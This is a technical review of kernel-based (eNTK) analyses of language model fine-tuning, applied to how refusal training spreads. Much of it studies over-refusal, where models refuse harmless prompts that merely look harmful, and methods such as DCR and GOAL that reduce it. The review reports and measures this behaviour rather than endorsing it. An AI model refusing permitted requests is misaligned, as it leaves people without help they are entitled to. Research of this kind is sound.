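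*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2023) gives two conditions for fine-tuning to follow a fixed kernel. The first, linearisation, is that the change in the output is close to the gradient times the change in the weights. The second, fixed features, is that the gradients after training are close to those before it. A researcher can compute the eNTK of any model, but the kernel's predictions are reliable only if both conditions hold.

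### Kernel regression against fine-tuning on 14 tasks

Wei and colleagues found in 2022 that kernel regression with the eNTK came within 6 percentage points of fine-tuning on several image recognition tasks. Malladi and colleagues extended the comparison to 14 language tasks, using RoBERTa-base, a model with 125 million weights pretrained to fill in missing words.

They turned each task into a missing-word problem. For a film review, they appended "It was" and a blank, then compared the model's logits for "great" and "terrible". This method, prompt-based fine-tuning, needs no new layers. They trained on 16 or 64 examples per label and repeated each experiment on five random selections of examples. With 64 examples per label, the average accuracies on four of the tasks were:

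| Task | Before training | Fine-tuning | Kernel regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 79.0% | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Whether one text implies another (RTE) | 53.1% | 68.9% | 66.5% |
| Implied, contradicted or neither (SNLI) | 49.8% | 77.3% | 65.5% |
| Type of question (TREC) | 27.4% | 93.2% | 77.8% |

On 10 of the 14 tasks, kernel regression came within 10% of fine-tuning at both training-set sizes. The same paper also gives a looser count of 12.

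Two different procedures can both solve an easy task, so similar accuracy does not prove that fine-tuning followed the kernel. Malladi and colleagues therefore tested the two conditions directly, and 8 tasks consistently passed. Their thresholds were generous. The linearised model had to recover only half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the kernel's entries could change by up to twice their original size on average. The kernel changed noticeably even on SST-2, one of the best tasks, where the average relative change was 0.39 with 16 examples per label and 0.66 with 64.

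The accuracy of kernel regression depended heavily on the wording around the blank. On SST-2 with 16 examples per label, it reached 88.3% with the full prompt, against 89.0% for fine-tuning. With no prompt and a new output layer, it reached 62.3%, against 79.7% for fine-tuning. When Malladi and colleagues kept the blank but removed "It was", kernel regression fell to 78.3%, while fine-tuning fell only to 88.1%.

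They explain this with a theorem about tasks that resemble pretraining. Suppose that as the pretrained model gets wider, the derivative of the loss with respect to its output tends to zero on every example of the task. An infinitely wide model would then solve the task without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning therefore only has to adjust the model slightly, and under further technical assumptions both conditions hold in the infinite-width limit.

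There is little evidence for the assumption. Malladi and colleagues compared RoBERTa-base with the wider RoBERTa-large on nine tasks, and the average derivative fell on four, stayed the same on two and rose on three. The larger model is also deeper, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of width. Performance before fine-tuning did not reliably predict where the kernel would work. Kernel regression did well on RTE, where RoBERTa had started close to chance, but badly on SNLI, where RoBERTa had started well above chance.

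For refusal training, the assumption fits some models better than others. If we consider only the choice between a refusal and a compliant answer, the derivative of the imitation loss with respect to the margin has size $1/(1+e^{m})$, which is 0.12 at a margin of +2 and 0.88 at −2. The theorem therefore applies better to making a cautious model slightly more consistent than to teaching a compliant model to refuse. It gives only a sufficient condition, so a compliant model could still follow its kernel, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

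None of the 14 tasks involved writing a reply, and the training sets were much smaller than typical refusal data. With 512 examples per label, the gap between the kernel and fine-tuning narrowed from 15 points to 9 on TREC but widened from 4 to 9 on MRPC, a paraphrase task.

### What changes with Adam

The kernel formula assumes plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimiser that scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. Early in training, this comes close to moving every weight by the same amount in the direction that reduces the loss. For this simplified optimiser, Malladi and colleagues derived the kernel

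$$k_{\text{sign}}(x,x_i) = \nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_\theta f(x_i)),$$

where $x_i$ is the training example and the sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1.

Switching from the plain gradient descent kernel to the sign kernel can reverse the predicted effect of training. Suppose a model has two weights, and the margin's gradient is (3, 0.1) on prompt A and (1, −2) on prompt B. Under plain gradient descent the similarity is 3 − 0.2 = 2.8, so training the model to refuse either prompt raises the margin on the other. Under the sign kernel, the influence is no longer symmetric. Training on A changes the margin on B in proportion to 1 − 2 = −1, so the margin on B falls. Training on B changes the margin on A in proportion to 3 − 0.1 = 2.9, so the margin on A rises.

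In the 14-task experiments, the choice of optimiser made little difference. With a prompt, Adam and gradient descent differed in accuracy by at most 4 percentage points, and a symmetric version of the sign kernel performed about as well as the ordinary kernel. The asymmetric version did much worse on TREC, with an accuracy of about 21%, possibly because it requires a non-standard regression method. The derivation covers only early training. Malladi and colleagues cite concurrent work by Littwin and Yang, who found that no kernel describes Adam in general when batches are large.

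### What the kernel implies for LoRA

LoRA trains two thin matrices, one initialised to zero and the other randomly, so only the zero matrix has a non-zero gradient at the first step. That gradient is the full weight matrix's gradient multiplied by the random matrix, which makes it a random projection of the full gradient. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, random projections into enough dimensions approximately preserve inner products. Malladi and colleagues conclude that if full fine-tuning follows a kernel, LoRA of sufficient rank follows nearly the same one. Refusals taught with LoRA should then generalise to the same unseen prompts as refusals taught by full fine-tuning.

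The required rank can be large. Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, proved a version for a simple linear model, in which the approximation holds within a relative tolerance $\epsilon$ with probability at least

$$1-4\exp\!\big(-(\epsilon^2-\epsilon^3)\,r/4\big)$$

for LoRA of rank $r$. At the common rank of 8, this expression is negative for every tolerance, so the theorem guarantees nothing. It first becomes positive at rank 38, with a tolerance of about two thirds. The case for low ranks is therefore empirical. Malladi and colleagues found similar accuracy with LoRA and full fine-tuning on several tasks, and Tomihari and Sato found that the kernels of the two methods had similarly shaped spectra.

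LoRA changes the overall scale of the kernel by a factor that depends on the rank and on the size of the random weights. If LoRA's matrices are the only trained weights, a different learning rate can compensate. If the last layer is trained as well, the factor changes how much the rest of the network contributes relative to that layer. On one small dataset, Tomihari and Sato measured a contribution from the lower layers about 600 times smaller with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, while the last layer's contribution was the same.

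### Linear probing followed by fine-tuning

Tomihari and Sato mainly study a two-stage method that first trains only a classifier's last layer (linear probing) and then trains the whole network (fine-tuning). Earlier work had found that the combination often performs better than either stage alone, including on out-of-distribution data.

Write the model as $f(x)=V\phi(x)+b$, where $\phi(x)$ is the list of features entering the last layer and $V$ is that layer's weight matrix. The eNTK is then the sum of two parts:

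$$K(x,x_i) = \big(\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x_i)+1\big)I \;+\; V\,\frac{\partial\phi(x)}{\partial\theta}\,\frac{\partial\phi(x_i)}{\partial\theta}^{\!\top} V^\top.$$

The left part comes from training the last layer and depends on how similar the two inputs' features are. The right part comes from training the layers below. $V$ appears twice in it, so doubling $V$ quadruples this part's effect on the output but only doubles the change in the features. With a larger $V$, fine-tuning can reach a given output with a smaller change in the features.

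In their experiments with RoBERTa-base, linear probing increased the size of $V$ on one dataset from about 1 to 25, while ordinary fine-tuning left it almost unchanged. The larger they made $V$ by hand before fine-tuning, the less the features changed. Probing also leaves smaller errors for fine-tuning to correct, which further reduces the feature change. A large $V$ makes the predicted probabilities too extreme, but dividing the logits by a constant afterwards largely corrects this.

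Smaller feature changes matter for unseen inputs. Tomihari and Sato show that fine-tuning a model with linear features leaves the features unchanged on any input orthogonal to all the training inputs. But the last layer adapts to the changed features of the training inputs, so it may no longer suit the unchanged ones.

A language model can learn to refuse without a new last layer, because its existing one already converts features into logits for every token. In this respect, refusal training is more like the second stage of the method, or prompt-based fine-tuning, than like training a new classifier. This lends some support to the kernel account, although the existing layer was trained to predict text, not specifically to refuse.

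### Keeping fine-tuning close to the linear model

A developer can also try to enforce the conditions. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, add a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights, so that training minimises

$$\sum_i (f_\theta(x_i)-y_i)^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2.$$

They then bound the distance between the outputs of the fine-tuned network and those of its linear expansion, $\bar f$, on the training inputs $X$. After training for time $t$,

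$$\lVert f_t(X)-\bar f_t(X)\rVert \le 2L^2E\left(\frac{4L'E}{\lambda}+1\right)\left(t-\frac{1-e^{-\lambda t}}{\lambda}\right).$$

$E$ is the size of the pretrained model's error on the training data, $L$ limits how fast the outputs can change with the weights, and $L'$ limits how fast the gradients can change. The theorem assumes squared loss, very small gradient steps, a constant $\lambda$, and that both limits hold within a distance $r$ of the pretrained weights. A penalty of at least $2EL/r$ keeps the weights within that distance throughout training.

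The bound keeps growing in long training runs, in proportion to $t$ with the penalty and $t^2$ without it. It also doesn't shrink to zero as the penalty becomes very strong, because the linear model in the proof trains without the penalty. A very strong penalty keeps the real network near its starting point while the linear model goes on to fit the data. The theorem also covers only the training inputs, so it does not directly limit the error on an unseen prompt.

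Rahimi Afzal and colleagues tested the penalty by training RoBERTa-base with rank-8 LoRA. They used AdamW, a variant of Adam, and the usual classification loss, so the experiments fall outside the theorem's assumptions. They also applied the penalty only to weights whose movement away from the start was not reducing the loss. Some of their results, on film-review sentiment (SST-2) and on judging whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA), were:

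| Penalty $\lambda$ | SST-2: gap to linear model | SST-2: accuracy | CoLA: gap to linear model | CoLA: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.71 | 89.3% | 1.06 | 74.6% |
| 10 | 2.30 | 91.2% | 1.12 | 79.6% |
| 5 | 2.64 | 91.5% | 1.39 | 80.4% |
| 1 | 3.22 | 92.8% | 1.27 | 80.2% |
| 0.1 | 3.40 | 92.4% | 1.28 | 80.2% |
| 0 | 2.79 | 91.6% | 1.47 | 79.7% |

Strong penalties brought the network closer to its linear expansion, and reduced accuracy only slightly up to $\lambda=10$. Weak penalties were less useful. On SST-2, the gap between the network and its expansion was larger at $\lambda=0.1$ and $\lambda=1$ than with no penalty, even though the weights had moved less. Distance from the pretrained weights therefore does not reliably measure how linear the training was.

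The test of the assumptions is also incomplete. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues estimated how fast the output changes as the input changes, but $L$ in the theorem concerns changes in the weights. They also state that their analysis does not cover fine-tuning without the penalty, which is how most developers train refusals.

### One training step, term by term

The squared loss makes the whole of training solvable but is not what imitation training uses. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, analyse a single step with the actual loss. When the model trains on prompt $x$ with the target token $y$, its log-probabilities on another prompt $x'$ change by

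$$\Delta\log\pi(y\mid x') = -\eta\,A(x')\,K(x',x)\,G(x,y)+O(\eta^2).$$

The left side is a list with one entry per vocabulary token, $\pi$ is the model's probabilities, and $\eta$ is the learning rate.

$G(x,y)$ is the error on the training prompt. Its entry for each token is the model's probability for that token, with 1 subtracted for the target. If the model gives the target a probability of 0.12, the target's entry is −0.88 and the other entries add up to +0.88. Because of the minus sign in the formula, the step raises the target's logit and lowers the others, lowering the most likely wrong tokens the most. As the model learns the example, $G$ and the example's effect approach zero.

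$K(x',x)$ is the eNTK of the logits. It is a matrix because an error on any token at $x$ can cause the training step to change any token's logit on $x'$. If only the last layer trains, $K$ is a single number, the inner product of the two prompts' features, times the identity matrix. An error on a token then affects only the same token's logit on the other prompt. When lower layers train too, raising the logit of "Sorry" on one prompt can also raise the logit of "I" on another.

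$A(x')$ converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. It equals $I-\mathbf{1}\pi(x')^\top$, which subtracts the average logit change, weighted by the current probabilities on $x'$, from each logit's change. This is necessary because probabilities must add up to 1, and raising every logit equally leaves them unchanged.

Suppose the vocabulary contains only "refuse" and "comply", and the margin is −2 on both prompts. Take $\eta=0.5$ and let $K$ be 0.9 times the identity. One step of refusal training on $x$ raises the logit of "refuse" on $x'$ by 0.40 and lowers that of "comply" by 0.40. After the correction by $A$, the log-probability of "refuse" rises by 0.70 and that of "comply" falls by 0.09. The margin rises by 0.79, the same as the change in the logit difference. $A$ always cancels out of a margin between two single tokens, so it can be ignored when only the margin matters.

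The remaining term, $O(\eta^2)$, accounts for the curvature that the linear approximation ignores. It is small for one small step but can build up over thousands of steps.

Even with a constant kernel, multiplying the effect of the first step by the number of steps overestimates the total change, because $G$ shrinks as the model learns. In the two-token example, the training prompt has a similarity of 1 with itself, and the first step raises its margin by 0.88. Ten steps of that size would take the margin from −2 to +6.8, but if we recompute $G$ after every step, it reaches only about +2.0.

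A real run also trains on many other prompts, and each one changes the errors on the others, so a prediction has to add up the effects of every step in order. If the kernel changes too, the researcher must recompute it along the way. Tomihari and Sato avoid this by treating fine-tuning as one pass over the data with all errors fixed at their starting values, a simplification they list as a limitation.

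### When the output is a sequence

A refusal consists of many tokens, and each position has its own error and its own gradients. The change at position $j$ of a response to $x'$ is the sum of the effects of all the positions $l$ in the training response:

$$\Delta\log\pi_j = -\eta\sum_l A_j\,K_{j,l}\,G_l + O(\eta^2).$$

A language model predicts each token of a response from the prompt and the response so far. Two unrelated prompts therefore become more alike as inputs when both are followed by the same words, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't". Training on the later tokens of a refusal may then change how the model continues many other refusals, but have less effect on whether it starts one.

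To predict the change in the full refusal margin, we apply the formula to every token of the refusal and of the compliant answer, sum the results for each, and take the difference between the two totals. This prediction covers only those two fixed strings. When the model writes its own reply, a different first token changes the input at every later position, so a small change at the start can lead to a completely different response.

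### Computing the kernel for billions of weights

For a model with 8 billion weights, the gradient of one output takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Storing one gradient for each of 2,000 training prompts would take 32 terabytes. The full kernel is far larger, because the matrix $K$ for a single pair of positions has 10 billion entries when the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. Researchers therefore have to reduce the number of outputs, weights or examples.

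The least compute-intensive way to reduce the outputs is to use only the first token of the reply, for instance the log-odds that it begins a refusal. Each prompt then needs only one gradient, but like other scores based on the opening of a reply, this one ignores everything that comes later.

A researcher can also compute the kernel from only some of the weights, such as one layer or LoRA's matrices, because the kernel is a sum over layers. This gives the full kernel if training changes only those weights. Otherwise, it omits layers that may have contributed similarities of the opposite sign. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues used about 37,000 LoRA weights and a sample of 32 examples. For a set of Yelp reviews, the calculation took about four minutes, compared with nearly 13 hours for fine-tuning. Thirty-two examples can be enough to estimate the overall range of the eigenvalues, but they provide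 little information about a rare topic that none of them covers.

Random projection keeps all the weights but compresses each gradient into a shorter list of random combinations of its entries. This approximately preserves the inner products between gradients. With 1,000 numbers per gradient, the typical error in the cosine similarity of two gradients is about 0.03, so a similarity of 0.5 remains clearly positive but one of 0.01 can easily come out negative. These errors matter if refusal generalises to an unfamiliar format through many weak similarities.

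Researchers often reduce the matrix $K$ to a single number by taking its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Tomihari and Sato use this norm to compare the sizes of the kernel's two parts. The norm measures how strongly two prompts are connected but not the direction of the influence, because squaring removes the signs. In the two-token example, kernels of +0.9 and −0.9 times the identity have the same norm, but a step of refusal training on $x$ raises the margin on $x'$ by 0.79 under the positive kernel and lowers it by the same amount under the negative one. A large norm can therefore accompany more refusals, fewer refusals, or a change in wording that leaves the margin unchanged.

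Whether a training example helps or harms depends on the other examples as well as on the signed kernel. In the earlier case with harmful prompt A and harmless prompt B, B's weight was −0.83, but it would have been zero without A in the data. In *Helpful or Harmful Data?*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) study this problem for fine-tuned classifiers. The usual method scores an example by removing it and measuring the change in accuracy, but they found that the sign of this score often flips when the rest of the dataset is resampled. The Shapley value, which averages an example's effect over many subsets of the data, has a more stable sign but would normally require fine-tuning the model on every subset.

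Wang and colleagues replace those runs with kernel regression. They compute the eNTK once for all the examples and take the kernel for any subset from the same table. A developer could use the same approach to estimate how adding or removing refusal examples would change the margin on an unseen prompt, without retraining the model each time. Their formula leaves out the pretrained model's starting output, which would have to be added back for refusals. Malladi and colleagues included the starting output in their kernel predictions and tuned its scale on separate examples.

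## Why refusals spread to harmless prompts that look harmful

Researchers have tested the kernel account directly on refusal training by studying over-refusal. According to this account, refusals spread to harmless prompts that look harmful because the gradients of these prompts resemble those of harmful prompts.

### Refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rise together

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the training recipe of Bianchi and colleagues on three newer base models: Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. The data combined 20,000 ordinary instructions with 1,000 harmful prompts, for which GPT-4o wrote safe refusals. After training, the two larger models responded safely to over 90% of harmful prompts and the smallest to about 75%. All three also refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that looked harmful.

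They followed three prompts through the training of Qwen2.5-1.5B to see how these refusals developed. One asked about "terminating people I don't like", one about how to "eliminate jobs at my company", and one about how a hurricane forms. For each prompt, they added up the model's probabilities for a fixed set of refusal phrases. The totals for the first two prompts rose and fell together. Even the hurricane prompt's total reached about 10% in the early and middle phases of training, although the model still answered it normally. In the two larger models, that total barely changed.

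A larger comparison on Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 250 harmless prompts that look harmful, 300 harmful prompts and 300 ordinary prompts, also showed a rise for all three kinds. This fits a kernel with a large shared component.

### Measuring similarity during refusal training

Lu and colleagues then estimated the kernel of the logits, $K(x',x)$, for the first token of the reply. They kept only the tokens with the largest logits and the gradients of some weights, such as those in the last few layers. For each of these tokens, they computed the gradient of its logit on prompt $x$, moved the weights a tiny distance along that gradient in both directions, and recorded how the logits on $x'$ changed. The changes form one column of the matrix. They condensed the result into a single similarity score:

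$$s(x',x) = \frac{\lVert K(x',x)\rVert_F}{\lVert K(x',x')\rVert_F}.$$

They averaged this score over 25 harmful and 25 seemingly harmful prompts from XSTest, plus 25 ordinary instructions. The score between harmful and seemingly harmful prompts was high and stayed roughly constant throughout training. They conclude that ordinary refusal training leaves the similarity between prompts unchanged, so refusals inevitably spread from harmful prompts to seemingly harmful ones.

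There is other evidence that the two kinds of prompt are similar inside the model. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) reports that on three models, the internal representations of over-refused prompts had a higher cosine similarity to those of malicious prompts than those of normal prompts did. This is mainly relevant to the last layer's part of the kernel.

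The score has weaknesses as a test of the kernel account. A Frobenius norm has no sign, so a high score does not show that training on one prompt makes the model more likely to refuse the other. The rising refusal probabilities show the direction of the effect for groups of prompts, but not for individual pairs. A constant score is also weaker evidence than a constant kernel, because the entries of $K$ can change without changing the ratio of norms.

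The score also divides by the kernel of only one of the two prompts. With a single output, a prompt $x$ whose gradient is three times as long as that of $x'$ gets a score of 0.9 even if the cosine similarity of the gradients is only 0.3. Longer gradients for seemingly harmful prompts might therefore explain why these prompts had higher scores with ordinary prompts than ordinary prompts had with each other. Lu and colleagues suggest that imperfections from pretraining are the cause and say that the consequences are not fully understood.

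Nor does high similarity make over-refusal inevitable, since harmless training examples can cancel the spread.

### Separating the prompts before refusal training

If high similarity causes over-refusal, lowering it before refusal training should help. Lu and colleagues do this with a stage called Discernment via Contrastive Refinement (DCR), which uses contrastive learning to train the model on pairs of prompts instead of on responses. It trains a middle layer to produce similar activations for two prompts of the same kind, and dissimilar ones for a harmful prompt and a seemingly harmful one. The loss puts most weight on the pairs furthest from this goal, and later layers stay frozen. DCR used 500 harmful prompts and the 250 harmless prompts of XSTest, and took less than a minute, compared with about 20 minutes for the refusal training that followed.

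The control copies skipped this stage but had the XSTest prompts in their fine-tuning data. The table gives the share of harmless prompts that the models answered in the hard subset of OR-Bench and in OKTest, a set of 300 prompts that GPT-4 built around harmful words. The last column gives the share of safe responses to 938 harmful prompts.

| Model | Training | OR-Bench | OKTest | Safe responses |
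|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Refusal training only | 72% | 75% | 72% |
| | XSTest prompts added to the data | 69% | 76% | 77% |
| | DCR, then refusal training | 83% | 86% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Refusal training only | 34% | 87% | 95% |
| | XSTest prompts added to the data | 53% | 85% | 95% |
| | DCR, then refusal training | 71% | 94% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B | Refusal training only | 59% | 89% | 93% |
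| | XSTest prompts added to the data | 59% | 87% | 91% |
| | DCR, then refusal training | 85% | 92% | 91% |

DCR helped all three models on both test sets, most of all Qwen2.5-7B on OR-Bench, with little or no loss of safety. The control shows that the XSTest prompts alone do not account for the gain, though it is not a perfect match because DCR also used 500 extra harmful prompts. But a judge preferred the answers of the two larger DCR models to those of the ordinarily trained ones in only 46% of comparisons, and DCR lowered Llama-3-8B's scores on two multiple-choice tests by 5 to 6 points. The paper also gives two different OR-Bench results for the main Qwen2.5-1.5B run, 83% in some tables and 93% in others.

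After the contrastive stage, the similarity score between harmful and seemingly harmful prompts fell substantially, while the scores for other pairs changed little. But the 25 seemingly harmful prompts in this measurement came from XSTest, and the contrastive stage had trained on all of XSTest's harmless prompts, so the drop shows that DCR separated prompts used in its training. The gains on OR-Bench and OKTest show that DCR also helps on new prompts, but nobody measured whether the similarity fell for those prompts too.

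Lu and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why the stage should work. For a model whose later layers are frozen, their proposition states that

$$\lVert K(x',x)\rVert_F \le c\,h_{x'}^\top Q\,h_x + \Delta,$$

where $h_x$ is the activation for prompt $x$ at the chosen layer, $Q$ weights its features, $c$ limits how strongly the later layers react, and $\Delta$ is a small error. Contrastive learning reduces $h_{x'}^\top Q\,h_x$ and so lowers the bound. Even if the proposition were correct, lowering an upper bound would not guarantee a lower similarity. If the bound fell from 10 to 5 and the similarity was 2, the similarity could stay where it was.

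The proof also contains an error, because it shows that $a \le b$ and $b \ge c$ for three quantities and concludes that $a \le c$. The bound fails in a small example that satisfies all the assumptions. The example is a model with two features and two output tokens, in which each prompt's gradient matrix has the features on its diagonal and the later layers pass them on unchanged. For the activations (1, 1) and (1, −1), the right-hand side of the bound is 1 − 1 = 0, but the kernel is the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and −1, whose norm is about 1.41.

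The valid part of the proof bounds the similarity by the product of the sizes of the two gradient matrices. Contrastive learning changes the angle between the activations, but that product does not depend on the angle. The support for DCR therefore comes from its experimental results.

Those results have replicated only partly. When Chen and colleagues used DCR to train four models that had already had safety training, three of them complied with more hard OR-Bench prompts than they did after ordinary fine-tuning, with compliance rising from 66% to 73% on Llama-2-7B-Chat. But on Gemma-7B-it, compliance on XSTest fell from 81% to 72%, and safe responses on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 96% to 89%. On the newer Qwen3-8B, DCR was no better than ordinary fine-tuning on any of five over-refusal tests. Ordinary fine-tuning was a stronger baseline here because its data included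 seemingly harmful prompts with helpful answers.

### How harmful examples pull on a harmless prompt

Chen and colleagues keep the sign that a norm discards. Take a harmless prompt with a helpful answer $y$ and a refusal $y'$. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss $-\log p(y)$, and let $g'$ be the gradient of $-\log p(y')$. The gradient of the refusal margin is then $g - g'$. Let $\bar g$ be the average loss gradient on harmful prompts paired with refusals. A training step on those prompts moves the weights by $-\eta\bar g$, and the first-order expansion gives

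$$\Delta m = -\eta\,(g-g')\cdot\bar g + O(\eta^2) = \eta\,(g'-g)\cdot\bar g + O(\eta^2).$$

The step therefore raises the margin on the harmless prompt if $\bar g$ aligns better with the gradient for refusing that prompt than with the gradient for answering it. This follows from applying the one-step kernel formula to the margin and averaging over the harmful prompts.

Their first proposition divides the effect into two parts. They stack the gradients of many harmful prompts into a matrix and use singular value decomposition to find the 10 directions that capture the most squared length, or energy. If $P$ projects a gradient onto these directions, then

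$$(g'-g)\cdot\bar g = \underbrace{P(g'-g)\cdot P\bar g}_{A} + \underbrace{(I-P)(g'-g)\cdot(I-P)\bar g}_{R}.$$

The cross terms vanish because the two parts are at right angles. If $A > |R|$, the sum is positive, and a small enough step raises the margin.

Suppose a model has two weights, $P$ keeps only the first coordinate, and $\bar g = (3, 1)$, so the subspace holds 90% of the energy of $\bar g$. If $g'-g = (1, -2)$, then $A = 3$ and $R = -2$, and the margin rises by $\eta$. If $g'-g = (1, -4)$, then $R = -4$ and the margin falls, even though the subspace still holds 90% of the energy. If $g'-g = (1, 4)$, the margin rises by $7\eta$ although $A$ is smaller than $R$. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

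Gradients from harmful prompts are concentrated in a few directions partly because the target responses are refusals. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, 10 directions held 78% of the energy of individual gradients from 200 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The figure was 57% when 200 ordinary prompts were paired with the same refusals, and 29% when those ordinary prompts were paired with helpful answers. Refusal text accounts for more than half of the difference between 78% and 29%. After each group's average gradient was subtracted, the figures were 59%, 32% and 24%, so harmful prompts produce some concentration beyond a shared refusal direction.

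### How well the predicted pull matches the actual change

To test the proposition, Chen and colleagues used 200 harmful and 200 seemingly harmful prompts held out of training. They computed $A$ and $R$ after each of five training epochs and repeated this with five random seeds. They then took one step along the average harmful gradient, measured how each margin changed, and restored the weights.

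| Model | Energy of $\bar g$ in the subspace | Prompts with $A > \lvert R\rvert$ | Median of $A/\lvert R\rvert$ | Rank correlation of predicted and actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B-it | 0.89 | 77–80% | 1.25 | 0.37 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.82 | 70–74% | 1.16 | 0.24 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.85 | 80–84% | 1.24 | 0.35 |

The first-order calculation therefore predicts that training on harmful prompts increases the preference for refusal on at least 70% of the seemingly harmful prompts. The true share could be higher, since the margin can also rise when the condition fails. The share changed little over the five epochs.

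The ten directions do not capture the whole pull, because a median ratio of 1.16 means that $|R|$ is typically about 86% as large as $A$. Chen and colleagues expect $R$ to be relatively small because most of the energy of $\bar g$ lies in the subspace. But energy is a squared length, so when the subspace holds 82% of it, the part of $\bar g$ outside is still almost half as long as the part inside. If the harmless prompt's gradients also lie mostly outside the subspace, the two contributions can be similar in size.

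The correlations are the most direct comparison so far between a kernel prediction and an actual change in refusal. They are positive on all three models but low. A rank correlation of 0.37 corresponds to about 14% of the variation in ranks, and 0.24 to about 6%. The kernel predicts the usual direction of the change, but it predicts poorly on which harmless prompts refusal will change the most.

The low values are surprising, because a first-order prediction becomes exact as the step shrinks. The test's step size was the learning rate of the actual training, and curvature may already make the linear approximation fail within one step. Rounding could also explain the low values. The training used a 16-bit number format with only two to three significant digits. If the test step did too, rounding could have hidden very small changes in the margin, and the prediction may be better than it looks.

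The test also differs from ordinary refusal training because it used a plain gradient step, whereas the models were trained with AdamW. All three models had already had safety training, so they were over-refusing before the experiment began. Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 26% of the hard OR-Bench prompts at the start and 66% after ordinary fine-tuning on 200 harmful, 200 ordinary and 100 seemingly harmful prompts with appropriate responses. The harmful examples may have pushed the model towards refusal throughout, but the helpful answers outweighed them. The experiment measures this effect but doesn't show how over-refusal first develops.

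Chen and colleagues also lack a comparison group, because they checked the condition only on seemingly harmful prompts. Refusals have similar text whatever the prompt, so the gradient for refusing any harmless prompt should align to some extent with the gradients for harmful prompts. If the condition held just as often for ordinary prompts, it would explain a general tendency to refuse but not why over-refusal is most common on seemingly harmful prompts. They did find that the gradients for answering ordinary prompts helpfully have little similarity to harmful gradients, but this doesn't show how similar the gradients for refusing those prompts would be. They do not claim that this effect is the only cause of over-refusal.

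### Removing the refusal directions from the corrections

Chen and colleagues use this analysis to derive GOAL, a method that changes how the model learns from seemingly harmful prompts with helpful answers. For these prompts, GOAL replaces each gradient $g$ with $g - Pg$, which removes the part in the refusal subspace. It leaves the gradients of harmful prompts unchanged, so they still train the model to refuse.

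Removing part of the gradient for a helpful answer can reduce refusals. A step along $-Pg$, the removed part, raises the log-probability of the helpful answer by $\eta\lVert Pg\rVert^2$ and changes that of the refusal by $\eta\,Pg'\cdot Pg$. If the refusal gains more, this part of the step increases the refusal margin, so removing it helps. This condition, $Pg'\cdot Pg > \lVert Pg\rVert^2$, held for 70 to 76% of the held-out prompts. How strongly a prompt met the condition had a rank correlation of 0.24 to 0.33 with the final reduction in the margin.

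The projection lowered the average margin slightly more than ordinary fine-tuning did. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the margin fell from 0.215 before training to −0.093 with ordinary fine-tuning and −0.118 with the projection. Most of the improvement therefore came from the correctly answered examples. Chen and colleagues also checked that AdamW's rescaling does not undo the projection. After rescaling, only about 4% of the length of the projected gradients lay in the refusal subspace.

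The full method adds a contrastive loss, which trains the model to give harmful and seemingly harmful prompts different representations. These are some of the results on Llama-2-7B-Chat:

| Training | XSTest answered | OR-Bench (hard) answered | OKTest answered | Safe on JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 90% | 66% | 92% | 96% |
| Harmful examples at half weight | 90% | 69% | 97% | 86% |
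| Random directions removed | 85% | 60% | 88% | not reported |
| Directions of ordinary prompts removed | 80% | 51% | 79% | not reported |
| Refusal directions removed | 92% | 72% | 94% | 95% |
| Contrastive loss only | 91% | 69% | 94% | 96% |
| Both parts of GOAL | 95% | 77% | 97% | 96% |

Halving the weight of harmful examples reduced over-refusal on two of these three tests but made the model much less safe, as would be expected if the same gradients produce both wanted and unwanted refusals. GOAL avoided this trade-off. In a blind evaluation of 200 prompts by three people, it also reduced unwarranted refusals from 21.5% to 10% and raised the share of responses that were both helpful and correct from 66.5% to 76%.

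The control with random directions casts some doubt on the explanation. Ten random directions contain almost none of a gradient with over a million entries, so removing them should barely affect training. Yet compliance fell by 2 to 6 percentage points across five tests, even though the standard deviation between seeds for ordinary fine-tuning was below one point. This suggests that the runs also differed in some other way, with an effect about as large as the projection's benefit. The gain from GOAL as a whole is larger and appeared on several models, but it does not show how much removing the refusal directions contributes.

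Chen and colleagues list further limits. Most of their experiments used English prompts and models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and their automatic scores relied on a language model as judge.

### Trigger words and stock refusals

Another explanation is that models learn to associate particular words with refusal. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) describes earlier work by Shi and colleagues that traced over-refusal to shortcuts in attention to harmful words. Harmless wording can also become a cue. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) removed the explicitly harmful words from harmful training prompts and found that the harmless queries a model refused had hidden states closer to those of the remaining phrases than the harmless queries it accepted did. Kim and Kim added a stock refusal only to training responses whose prompt contained a chosen keyword, and concluded that the refusal's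 repetitive wording and its link to the keyword both affect over-refusal. These findings are largely compatible with the kernel account, since sharing a word is one reason two prompts can have similar gradients. Neither gradient study tests whether kernel similarity predicts refusals better than word overlap does.

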